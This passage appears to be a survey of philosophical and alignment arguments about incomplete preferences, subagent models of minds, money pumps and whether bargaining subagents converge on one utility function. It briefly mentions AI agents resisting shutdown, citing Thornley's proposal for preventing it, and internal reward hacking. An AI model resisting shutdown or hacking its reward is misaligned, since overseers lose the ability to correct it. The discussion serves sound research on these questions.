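An agent with hidden state, however, can waste resources without having a loop in its preferences. The candidate who paid the dean $60 for the contract she began with has a loop if she would do it all again. If she learns her lesson, her preferences as a full professor change, so the procedure splits "full professor" into a naive state and a wary one, and the loop disappears. A committee then fits her behaviour, but its members must have approved every trade that cost her the $60. A committee can therefore model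 some agents who waste resources, as well as those who never do.

### The claim about people

Wentworth argues that evolution and market competition both select against waste, which is a reason to expect surviving agents to have preferences without loops. There is no particular reason to expect either to select against path dependence, and human behaviour looks highly path-dependent. He therefore suggests that a person approximates a committee of utility maximizers, rather than a single utility maximizer as economists would say. He thinks this gives a theoretical basis to the old idea that people contain many subagents with competing wants, which constantly negotiate over what the person does.

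Wentworth also considers an AI that calculates human preferences directly from a scan of a complete human connectome, the map of every connection in a brain, rather than learning them by asking questions or offering choices, as many people imagine. The AI might find a single optimizer that approximately maximizes one utility function, or several that pursue different utilities and negotiate with one another. He expects that neither picture is complete but bets that the second is "much closer to reality".

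Because the graph argument covers only which swaps an agent makes, the bet about what is inside the agent needs support from psychology, neuroscience or experiments on artificial agents.

### Minds with parts and no veto

Kaj Sotala came to see the mind as a collection of subagents through psychotherapy and neuroscience. Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, draws on a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. In this model, different brain systems send the basal ganglia bids for or against an action. A strong bid causes the basal ganglia to inhibit the systems making competing bids, until one action is dominant enough to go ahead. For example, a person who smells smoke during dinner gets up, in this model, because the bid to leave outweighs the bid to keep eating.

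Some subagents in Sotala's account come close to having a veto. He takes the idea of protectors from Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy. Protectors are subagents that try to prevent a repeat of some past disaster, and their bids carry great weight. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe and developed a protector that makes him agree to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, and a second protector makes him avoid people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Eric may see that he would be better off saying no sometimes, but the part of him that plans can't overrule the protectors. Sotala explains akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, as a disagreement among subagents.

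Weighted bids and vetoes lead to different choices. Suppose the pepperoni member's score counts twice as much as the mushroom member's. Pepperoni has a total of 2 and mushroom a total of 1, so the pizza eater prefers pepperoni and has no gap. With fixed weights, adding up the bids always produces a complete ranking. Sotala thinks the weights change with the situation, and that stress in particular pushes people back toward old habits. If the mushroom member's bids counted for more on Tuesday than on Monday, the pizza eater might pay to swap mushroom for pepperoni on Monday and pay to swap back on Tuesday, whereas a committee with vetoes would refuse both swaps.

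A reader's comment under *Why Subagents?* suggests how the two pictures might fit together. In any decision, only some subagents care about the outcome and are strong enough to block it, and those subagents act like a committee that needs unanimous agreement. On this view the committee's membership changes from one decision to the next, so a person can have a gap in their preferences about pizza but not about holidays.

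Shard theory, due to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, makes the parts depend even more on context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as influences on decisions, each activated in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards and think reinforcement forms them. When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then become more likely in similar situations, which creates a lasting influence in favour of friendship.

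Every member of Wentworth's committee takes part in every decision, whereas a shard takes part only when the context activates it. Someone alone at her desk might prefer a quiet evening to a party, and an hour later, with a friend, prefer the party. She has a firm preference each time, so neither case involves a gap. You could still model her as a committee with vetoes by including who she is with in the state, as with the traveller's route. But shard theory doesn't rule out loops, and a person whose shards took turns in control could lose money the way the candidate did.

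Some later alignment writing treats this kind of inconsistency as possibly useful. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, by a participant in the MATS research programme, follows up a suggestion that inconsistent preferences could protect an agent against internal reward hacking, in which part of the agent finds a way to collect reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is still a proposal for a theory, without results.

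### Simulated agents with a module for each need

If minds are made of parts, that design may have some advantage. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, looked for one in simulated agents with four needs. An agent moved around a grid containing four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its internal level of each resource rose where that resource was plentiful and fell by 0.004 at every step. All four levels began at 0.5, and the agent's aim was to keep each at 5. It could see its own levels and the resources in a three-by-three patch around it, and it had 30,000 steps to learn, with no restarts.

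The researchers compared two designs, both of which used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The single agent had one neural network and received a reward for reducing a combined measure of all four shortfalls. The modular agent had four networks, each of which saw everything the single agent saw but received a reward only for bringing one level closer to its target. The modular agent added up the four networks' estimates of how good each move would be and took the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

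Learning agents of this type usually begin by moving at random to explore, and then do so less and less. The researchers varied the length of this random phase from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single agent improved as the phase got longer. The modular agent did well at every length, and with a one-step phase it matched or beat the best single agents. The researchers suggest that a network pursuing its own need takes the others to places they would not have visited, so the conflict itself produces exploration.

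At step 15,000 they also fixed one of the levels at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The single agent lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. In a fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) simulated agents in a variety of environments and found that modular agents coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. They suggest this may help explain why people have so long described themselves as having multiple selves.

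These results are early evidence that separate parts can help an agent learn. They are not evidence for vetoes, because the modular agent added up its networks' estimates, and the others outweighed any network with a mild objection. A strict veto would have worked badly for this agent. If two of the resources were food and water, for example, the food network could have blocked any step away from the food whenever the food level was below 5, however low the water level was.

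The two designs also had slightly different objectives. If one level was 4 short of its target and the rest were on target, the single agent's measure and the modules' total were both 16. If all four were 4 short, the single agent's measure was 32 and the modules' total was 64. The single agent's formula gave extra weight to the largest shortfall, which may explain some of the difference in performance.

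Later simulations also favour modular designs, though the modules are of different kinds. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, an agent with specialized modules learned a navigation task better than less specialized agents, and its paths resembled those of well-trained monkeys. Its modules divided the work by function, such as estimating position or controlling movement, so they had no competing preferences. *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning* describes agents with one sub-agent for each subtask and a meta-agent that coordinates them, which is closer to a company with a manager than to a committee. The researchers compared these agents with people in the same setting.

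The standard theory holds that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, argue that one of the main problems for this theory is the difficulty of learning several rewards at once, and propose a different account of what dopamine computes. If the brain does keep several rewards apart, that would support the idea that the mind has parts with their own goals, but it wouldn't show whether those parts have vetoes or add up their bids.

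### Whether the members exist

Gaps can arise without conflicting wants. Suppose someone cares only about money and has to choose between her current insurance policy and a new one, each with 40 pages of conditions. She can see that the new policy pays more after a flood and less after a burglary, but she can't work out which is better overall, so she keeps the one she has. She would switch to a policy that paid more in both cases. Her choices fit a committee with one member who cares about floods and another who cares about burglaries, but she has only one goal and lacks the time to compare the policies. The gap would close if she had enough time to do the calculation. On Gustafsson's account, her preferences never had a gap, because she would rank the policies if she compared them.

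A simple machine can fit the model just as well. A program that replaces a piece of software only when the new version is no slower and takes up no more space behaves exactly like a committee of two, one of whom cares about speed and the other about size. But nothing in the program pursues speed or plans how to get it. The program also has no way to trade a little speed for a lot of space, although the model might lead us to expect the two members to strike such a deal. A model can match every past choice and still mislead us about what the system would do if circumstances changed.

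Sotala allows for something similar in people. In a summary of the idea of subagents, he writes that the "parts" in "one part of me wants X, but another part of me wants Y" may be passive sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. Such a person would report an inner conflict and might show gaps in her preferences, but no subagents would be negotiating. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, also calls agency a leaky abstraction, a simplification that works until the details it leaves out start to affect behaviour. He was writing about people as agents, but the same caution applies to their parts.

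There is also an evolutionary argument that the committee members are real parts of the mind. If a mind consists of parts that each maximize a utility function and can each veto changes, then a small alteration to one part usually gives another mind of the same type, whose preferences still have no loops. If a mind behaves like a committee without having such parts, a small alteration is likely to introduce a loop, which leads to some waste. Minds that really have parts should therefore be easier for evolution to improve. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that evolution works this way. Dulberg and colleagues come closest, but they compared two designs they had built by hand, so their results don't show which one evolution would produce.

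The answer affects what an AI system should do with a person's values once it has learned them. *Selection processes for subagents* raises the possibility that human values resemble a market of subagents, and that an AI that absorbed them would contain several maximizers. It expresses doubt that making all of a brain's subagents more intelligent and better at communicating would produce something that reliably pursued what the person would want on reflection. If the subagents are real, amplifying them could upset the balance between them that makes up the person's character. If the person is like the insurance customer, there is no such balance to preserve, and the system could help most by reading the 40 pages for them.

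## The argument that rational preferences have no gaps

The insurance customer would rank her two policies if she read them through. The patient's case is harder because she has weighed the two treatments and still can't decide how much length of life is worth against quality. Some philosophers think that anyone in her position is making a mistake. Their best-known argument is that a gap can leave her paying for something she could have kept for free. Others argue that gaps clash with principles about gambles that are too plausible to give up.

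### A pump with two steps

Ruth Chang, who went on to defend gaps, suggested the simplest money pump against them in 1997, and Gustafsson develops it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose a patient has a place booked for treatment A, and the clinic asks whether she would like to move to treatment B. If she stays with A, the offers end. If she moves, she will then choose between keeping B and returning to A for a $100 fee, an outcome labelled A-. She knows all this in advance.

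The money pump is non-forcing. The gaps in her preferences permit both moves, which together leave her with A- when she could have had A, but nothing compels her to make either. Gustafsson thinks the scheme is a poor way to make money, since the clinic may end up merely swapping one treatment for the other.

He argues that she must nevertheless take a precaution:

1. Moving from A to B and then to A- is irrational, because she knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free.
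2. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice.
3. Moving from B to A- is not irrational. By then A is no longer on offer, and she doesn't prefer B to A-.
4. So the irrational choice is the move from A to B.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do afterwards. So the move from A to B is irrational even if she would then have stayed with B.

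She can therefore avoid this pump by refusing B whenever an offer of A- will follow, but that precaution lets the clinic charge her in a longer pump.

### A pump that compels her

Suppose the patient's gap survives slightly larger changes. She can't rank B against A with a $200 fee, or A against B with a $100 fee. The clinic announces four offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
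| 1 | A with a $100 fee | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A with a $200 fee | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B for free | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B with a $100 fee | A for free |

She reasons backward from the last offer:

- At offer 4 she might choose either option, because she has a gap between them.
- At offer 3, refusing could leave her with B and a fee, which is worse than B, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. The precaution tells her to accept.
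- At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between A with a $200 fee and B. She has a gap here as well, so she might choose either.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave her with A and a $200 fee, which is worse than A with a $100 fee. Otherwise she gets B, which she doesn't prefer. The precaution tells her to pay the $100.

She pays $100 for a treatment she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers. This pump is forcing, because her preferences and the precaution together require her to accept the first offer. Gustafsson can make the loss as large as he likes by adding earlier rounds, provided her gap is not sensitive to small sums.

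The money pump works only if the gap remains when a fee is attached to either option. Gustafsson defends this assumption by saying that whatever perplexes the agent about the comparison should work in both directions. He lists ten premises for the argument, compared with six for his argument against cyclic preferences. These ten premises matter because his arguments for transitivity and for the standard form of independence both assume completeness.

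### Whether the past should count

The patient could escape by planning to refuse everything. At offer 4 she would keep A for free, which her preferences allow. The plan fails only if she can't count on herself to carry it out. Gustafsson thinks she can't because of a premise he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. On this premise, having already turned down B for free gives her no reason at offer 4 to turn down B with a fee. Step 3 of the argument for the precaution rests on the same premise.

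Gustafsson thinks the premise is sound because ignoring it means caring about sunk costs. Of the policies he considers for sticking to a plan, the biggest problem for his argument is the one he calls the conservative approach, on which the patient follows the plan she adopted unless she prefers to depart from it. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, and he accepts that his money pump would fail if rationality required following it. But he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan. When she made it, she did not prefer A to B with a fee. She ruled out B with a fee only because B for free was better, and at offer 4 she can no longer have B for free.

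In an online reply to a critic, Gustafsson adds that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify such a policy, because an agent could avoid them just as well by having complete preferences.

The patient might also say that she dislikes being exploited, so paying $100 for A when she could have had it free is a different and worse outcome than simply paying $100 for A. Gustafsson answers that if agents could describe outcomes as finely as they liked, they could excuse any series of choices. He also thinks it irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake.

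His opponents can fairly reply that separability is most attractive where following it does no harm. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can forget the past without loss, because the plan that was best at the start is still best later, but the patient can't. One can take the pump as a reason to give up either gaps or separability, and defenders of gaps propose policies that give up separability. The argument therefore shows that gaps are irrational only if it is also irrational to take account of what one has turned down.

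### Two boxes and a coin

Gaps also cause trouble in a single choice. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare described a case in which you have a gap between A and B that an extra dollar doesn't close. Someone tosses a fair coin out of your sight and fills two boxes. Box 1 holds A if the coin landed heads and B if it landed tails. Box 2 holds B plus a dollar if it landed heads and A plus a dollar if it landed tails. You may take one box.

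Suppose two utility functions represent your preferences, and each gives the dollar 0.1:

| Contents | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1, heads (A) | 10 | 0 |
| Box 1, tails (B) | 0 | 10 |
| **Box 1, expected** | **5** | **5** |
| Box 2, heads (B and $1) | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Box 2, tails (A and $1) | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| **Box 2, expected** | **5.1** | **5.1** |

On both functions, box 2 has an expected utility of 5.1 and box 1 has 5, so the representation theorem implies that you prefer box 2. But if you could see that the coin had landed heads, you would be comparing A with B and a dollar, and you would have no preference. You would also have no preference if you could see that it had landed tails. So you know that, however the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in box 2 to what is in box 1.

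The case for box 2 rests on a principle called stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives you at least as great a chance of something you like at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives you a greater chance. Each box gives you a one-in-two chance of something at least as good as A, and the same chance of something at least as good as B. Only box 2 gives you any chance of something at least as good as A plus a dollar.

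Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the principle with an example that has no preference gaps. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but you should take the first, because it gives you even chances of $4 and $2 instead of even chances of $3 and $1. It doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which prize.

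The case for being allowed to take box 1 rests on a principle called statewise maximality: if, no matter how things turn out, you wouldn't prefer one gamble's outcome to the other's, you needn't prefer that gamble. One argument for this is that you may defer to a version of yourself who knows how the coin landed. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails in other cases. Suppose one gamble gives A plus a dollar on heads and only A on tails, and another does the reverse. You should be indifferent between them, but your informed self would not be. So someone who relies on deference has to explain why you may defer to your informed self's lack of preference but not to its lack of indifference.

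Another argument, from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, is that decision theory should help us get outcomes we prefer, and choosing box 2 is certain not to do that. Lederman (2023) recounts in *Of marbles and matchsticks* that Schoenfield accuses her opponents of an "expected-value fetish", and that Ralf Bader answers that stochastic dominance is enough to favour box 2, whatever one thinks of expected value. Francis and Gustafsson think the argument miscounts what the agent cares about. Suppose A is a career as a lawyer and B a career as a poet. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. The two boxes offer the same chance of a fulfilling career, and box 2 offers a dollar more in expected salary, so everything the agent cares about is either balanced or in favour of box 2.

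They also argue for box 2 directly. Suppose A is an apple and B an orange, and add poison, which is worse than either in every respect. There are three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each row swaps the poison in the row above with a piece of fruit in another state. Her preferences have no gap between fruit and poison, so she should be indifferent to each swap, and by transitivity she should be indifferent between G1 and G4. By the sure-thing principle, she should ignore any state in which two gambles give the same prize. G1 and G4 both give poison in state 3, so they differ only in that the apple and the orange have changed places between states 1 and 2, and she should be indifferent to that change. So box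 1 is no better or worse than a box with the same prizes on opposite sides of the coin, and box 2 is that box with a dollar added on each side.

This is a strong argument. A defender of box 1 can resist it only by giving up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or by claiming that it matters which state the poison falls in.

Lederman adds another problem for box 1. His character Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, and values each additional one as much as the last. She has a gap over trades such as gaining four matchsticks for two marbles. She is offered two bets on the same coin toss. With the first, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four matchsticks on tails, so its average value is zero. With the second, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four marbles on tails, so it is worth one marble on average. She should surely prefer the marble bet. But she may have no preference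 between losing two marbles and losing four matchsticks on heads, or between winning four marbles and winning four matchsticks on tails. Statewise maximality would then allow her to choose the matchstick bet, even though it is worse and each bet involves only one kind of object.

Hare's puzzle helps the case for completeness because the two principles can conflict only if preferences have gaps. If an agent with complete preferences doesn't prefer the contents of box 2 on either side of the coin, she must like the contents of box 1 at least as much in both cases, so box 2 can't dominate. Anyone who finds both principles undeniable therefore has a reason to reject gaps. But if the replies in defence of taking box 2 work, we can keep gaps and give up only statewise maximality.

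### A gamble whose prizes nobody prefers

Under a weaker principle, negative dominance, you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second, even if those outcomes occur on different sides of the coin. Preferring Box 2 in Hare's puzzle satisfies this principle, because you prefer A and a dollar to A. But the holidaymaker violates it when she prefers a coin flip between the cabin and the festival to the seaside town, because she prefers neither of them to the town.

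Lederman shows how little it takes to produce a violation. Offer Mira a game that gives her four matchsticks and takes two marbles on heads, and does the reverse on tails. She prefers neither result to what she has. Now consider a fair four-sided die:

1. Its sides win four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, win four marbles and lose four marbles. Since she values each object steadily and doesn't mind risk, she should be indifferent between rolling it and keeping what she has.
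2. Add four marbles to the side that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the side that loses marbles. She should prefer the improved die to what she has.
3. Two sides now win four marbles, and one of them also loses four matchsticks. Together they are worth a gain of four marbles and a loss of two matchsticks. The other two sides are worth the reverse.
4. So the improved die is worth the same to her as the coin game, and she should prefer the game to what she has.

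Lederman finds the result bizarre. Mira would have no preference if she could choose freely among what she has and the game's two prizes, yet she must prefer a coin toss between those prizes to what she has. Step 4 relies on independence because it swaps parts of the improved die for results of equal worth.

Any agent represented by a set of utility functions satisfies independence, so Mira can't be represented that way if she values her collection as she does and obeys negative dominance. The alternative is to weaken independence, and Lederman (2023) constructs a consistent theory that does so in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. The theory keeps stochastic dominance, and under it an agent values a bet at its average whenever she can rank all the prizes. Lederman wants an explanation of why independence should fail before he accepts the theory.

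Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance, and they have a good example. A job comes with $160,000 a year and 35 days' holiday. You could instead take an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. If each extra dollar and each extra day is always worth the same to you, you will understandably prefer the sure offer, even though you may have a gap between it and each of the packages the gamble could give you.

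Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use negative dominance to argue that outcomes themselves can't be incomparable in value. Suppose that neither an artist's life nor a banker's life is better, and that slightly improving one wouldn't make it better than the other. A fair coin is tossed for two people. Under lottery 1, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. Under lottery 2, both become artists with slightly improved lives if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails.

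Each person has an even chance of either career under both lotteries, and the artist's life is slightly better under lottery 2, so lottery 2 seems better for both people and therefore better overall. But each outcome of lottery 2 is incomparable with each outcome of lottery 1, so by negative dominance lottery 2 is not better. A refined version improves only one person's life. There would be no contradiction if the careers were comparable. The same argument applies to the view that a life can be incomparable with never existing.

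As with Hare's boxes, let the careers score 10 and 0 on one utility function and 0 and 10 on the other, and let the improvement add 0.1. If we add up the two people's scores, lottery 1 always totals 10 and lottery 2 averages 10.1 on both functions, so someone who works with sets of utility functions would say that lottery 2 is better. This view rejects negative dominance, as it did for the holidaymaker. Tarsney and colleagues think that is the most natural response for a believer in incomparability, especially one who understands it as indeterminacy between complete rankings. But anyone who rejects negative dominance must also reject statewise maximality, and can no longer defend taking box 1.

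### Whether two things can be neither better, worse nor equal

Other arguments concern the meaning of "better". The philosophers Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue from language that if two things can be compared in height at all, one is at least as tall as the other, and that the same holds for "better" and all other comparatives. If they are right, apparent incomparability must have another source, such as ignorance or vagueness. Then it might be indeterminate which of two careers is better, even though one must be at least as good as the other.

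The philosopher Joseph Raz took the opposite view. The lawyer's career doesn't become better than the poet's when its salary rises by a dollar, and Raz called this insensitivity to improvements the mark of incommensurability. Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but she thinks they are still comparable because they are on a par, a fourth way for two things to compare. On either view, completeness is false as a claim about value.

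Defenders of incomplete preferences rely mainly on the evidence that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. Someone who accepts comparability can answer that the chooser doesn't know which career is better, and that adding a dollar to one of them doesn't resolve her uncertainty. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman finds it more plausible that at least some people, some of the time, have no hidden preference that more reflection would uncover.

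van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, identify three versions of the small-improvement argument and work out the conditions under which they reveal incompleteness. They conclude that none of the three need be a problem for rational choice. If there is a problem, they suggest, it may arise only when the underlying ranking is complete.

Lederman also asks what could require complete preferences if value itself is incomplete. Suppose Mira knows that trading two matchsticks for four marbles would be neither better nor worse for her than keeping what she has, nor exactly as good, and that nothing else is at stake. If someone urges her to form a preference, she can reply that no fact would make that preference correct. A person with contradictory beliefs can drop one, but Mira could meet the requirement only by adding a preference she has no reason to hold.

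He therefore thinks his own puzzle makes completeness only somewhat more likely. He suggests that gambles may be hard to rank because of something about gambles, not because of their outcomes. For example, the worth of a bundle of dollar bills is easy to settle, however much people disagree about the worth of casino bets.

### From irrational to unlikely

If one of these arguments succeeded, it would show that gaps are irrational or that value has no gaps, but not that capable agents lack them. Gustafsson's argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that being rational is not a matter of luck, so that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrational behaviour in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. He therefore doesn't claim, or need to claim, that anyone will ever meet the clinic with its four offers. But someone predicting how an artificial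 agent will turn out needs to know how often it will meet such offers, and whether its training would penalize it for remembering what it had refused. Lederman's puzzles concern what an agent should prefer, and they do Mira no harm if she declines the coin game.

The prediction would have better support if gaps made an agent worse off by its own lights in ordinary circumstances. An agent might have such a reason to lose its gaps if its subagents could all gain by a contract with one another. A proof that gaps are irrational would change less for a value learner than one might expect, because the people it learns from would still have them. When a critic pointed to ordinary human choices, Gustafsson replied that lots of people may be irrational. A system that filled in a person's gaps to make her rational would still have to choose which of many complete rankings to give her, and none of these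 arguments gives a reason to choose one over another.

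## The argument that subagents would bargain their way to one utility function

The members of a veto committee can sometimes all gain by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such agreements would turn the committee into a maximizer of one utility function. Wentworth credits Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, with changing his mind about vetoes. Soares retells their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth returned to the subject after the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed using preferential gaps to build AI agents that would not resist shutdown. That proposal would be less likely to work if capable agents tended to lose their gaps.

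### A contract over pizza

Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as the subagents. John and David must share a pizza, and they score the toppings differently:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can turn down both swaps and end up eating mushroom.

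Suppose that a quarter of the time the subagents have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy for it. The rest of the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They know these odds before they learn which case they are in, and they can agree in advance on how often each will accept a trade it dislikes.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
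|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both always give way | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always gives way, David one time in three | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would not agree to always give way, because he would lose anchovy too often. If he gives way one time in three, they have anchovy exactly as often as before and pepperoni in effect replaces mushroom, so both of them gain.

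### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The preferences over pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy fit this definition, as do the patient's, since she prefers treatment A to A- and has no preference between B and either of them. Any gap that passes the sweetening test makes an agent's preferences strongly incomplete.

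They claim that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always do better by filling in some of its gaps at random. In the pizza case, anchovy becomes more common as John gives way more often and less common as David does. Suppose both always give way. If anchovy is now more common than it was under the vetoes, John gives way less often until it is as common as before. If it is less common, David gives way less often instead. The frequency changes smoothly, so some probability of giving way restores it exactly. Any change in the other two toppings must then be a move from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. In the example, anchovy falls from 75 to 25 percent when both always give way, so David must give way less often. The method gains nothing if nobody ever offers anchovy for mushroom.

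An agent whose preferences are not strongly incomplete has a utility function, at least if there are finitely many options:

1. Put two options in the same group if the agent has no preference between them. This sorting is consistent. If she has no preference between X and Y or between Y and Z, she can't prefer X to Z, because Y would then be a third option unranked against both.
2. If she prefers some option X in one group to some option Y in another, she must also have a preference between X and every other member of Y's group, for the same reason.
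3. That preference must also favour X. If she preferred some Z in Y's group to X, she would prefer Z to Y by transitivity, but Z and Y are in the same group. The same reasoning applies to the other members of X's group.
4. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and each group's place in the ranking can serve as the utility of its members.

Such an agent might still have gaps in her preferences, refusing to swap two options in the same group in either direction. Wentworth and Lorell think the difference between this and indifference doesn't matter in practice, since any small incentive would be enough to make an indifferent agent trade. They conclude that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences always has a reason to change them, and that only utility maximizers have no such reason.

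### What the contract depends on

Wentworth and Lorell start from a rule under which the committee accepts a swap only if both members prefer the new pizza to the one they have, regardless of what offers may come later. Thornley objects to this myopic rule, which causes the loss. If John and David compared whole plans, both would expect more from the plan in the last row of the table than from refusing everything, so they could adopt it unanimously. They would be acting on a preference they already had between two lotteries over pizzas, and neither would have changed his mind about anchovy and pepperoni. The example shows that a committee should plan ahead, but not that its preferences should be complete.

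Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their subagents are inconsistent, in that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They think this can happen if something else, such as a designer, evolution or a training process, looks ahead and shapes the preferences of an agent that then trades myopically. If the subagents themselves look ahead throughout, a pizza's score has to include what they might later get for it. Mushroom is worth more if vegetarians keep offering better pizzas for it, and less as the time for trading runs out. The subagents would then have to agree on a policy that adjusts to time and information rather than a fixed ranking of toppings.

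The contract must also be binding. Wentworth and Lorell have the subagents draw random numbers as soon as they sign. With probability one third, David loses his veto and expects 2.25, which is less than he had before. Otherwise David keeps it, and John, who has given up his own, gets anchovy every time and scores 1, also less than before. Either way, one of them would rather return to the vetoes. Two people can ask a court to enforce their contract, but it is unclear what would enforce one inside a mind.

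They also have to agree on terms. If John always gives way, both gain as long as David gives way more than one time in six and less than two times in three. David would prefer a figure close to one sixth, and John one close to two thirds. Keeping anchovy constant gives one third, but neither has to accept that method. Each might also exaggerate how much he would lose. Wentworth and Lorell grant that a breakdown in bargaining could leave the committee with a dominated outcome.

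This contract gains each subagent 0.25, so they would leave it unsigned if working out the terms lost them more than that. A mind with thousands of gaps in its preferences would face thousands of such negotiations, or a single very complicated one.

Financial markets are a practical test of the argument, because traders can sign contracts and courts enforce them. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, a market should come to behave like a single utility maximizer, or "representative agent". They acknowledge that most economists think most real markets have no representative agent, and suggest that someone could therefore make money by arranging the missing contracts. Another explanation is that the contracts cost more to arrange than they are worth, in which case a group can keep its incomplete preferences indefinitely without wasting anything.

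### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The utility function that Wentworth and Lorell construct ranks pizzas but assigns no meaningful value to a gamble between them. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that covers gambles, and Mongin gives a general version in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. If a group and all its members satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever every member does, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

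The reasoning is short:

1. If two lotteries give each member the same expected utility, the group is indifferent between them. So the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities.
2. An even mixture of two lotteries gives each member the average of the two expected utilities. Because the group satisfies the axioms, it also gives the group the average of its two utilities. The same is true of any other mixture.
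3. A function that respects averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

For John and David, the choice of weights is awkward:

| Pizza | Equal weights | David counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 3 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 4 | 7 |
| Pepperoni | 5 | 7 |

With equal weights the pair would always take pepperoni when offered it, and David would be worse off than under the vetoes. If David counts double, the sum is the same for anchovy and pepperoni. John then always gives way, and David may give way as often as he likes. Any other ratio of weights leaves one of them worse off than under the vetoes. So the only utility function that fits their contract is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni, and they must remember separately that David agreed to give way one time in three. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out the general problem that the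 same weights may fit a whole range of bargains, not just the one the parties want. The problem is less serious when the parties can vary many things by small amounts, because a given set of weights then usually has one best plan.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group has complete preferences, so it cannot show that a group must have them. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow both the members and the group to have incomplete preferences. The group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums of the members' utility functions, not to a single sum. For example, if a committee acts only when every member agrees, its set includes the sums for every possible choice of weights.

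### When the members disagree about the facts

So far John and David have agreed on the odds of each offer. Suppose instead that David thinks there is a 10 percent chance that they will start with mushroom, and John thinks the chance is 50 percent. David expects to give up anchovy often and get little in return, so he will agree only if he concedes less than two ninths as often as John. John will agree only if David concedes more than half as often as John does, so no contract of this kind satisfies both.

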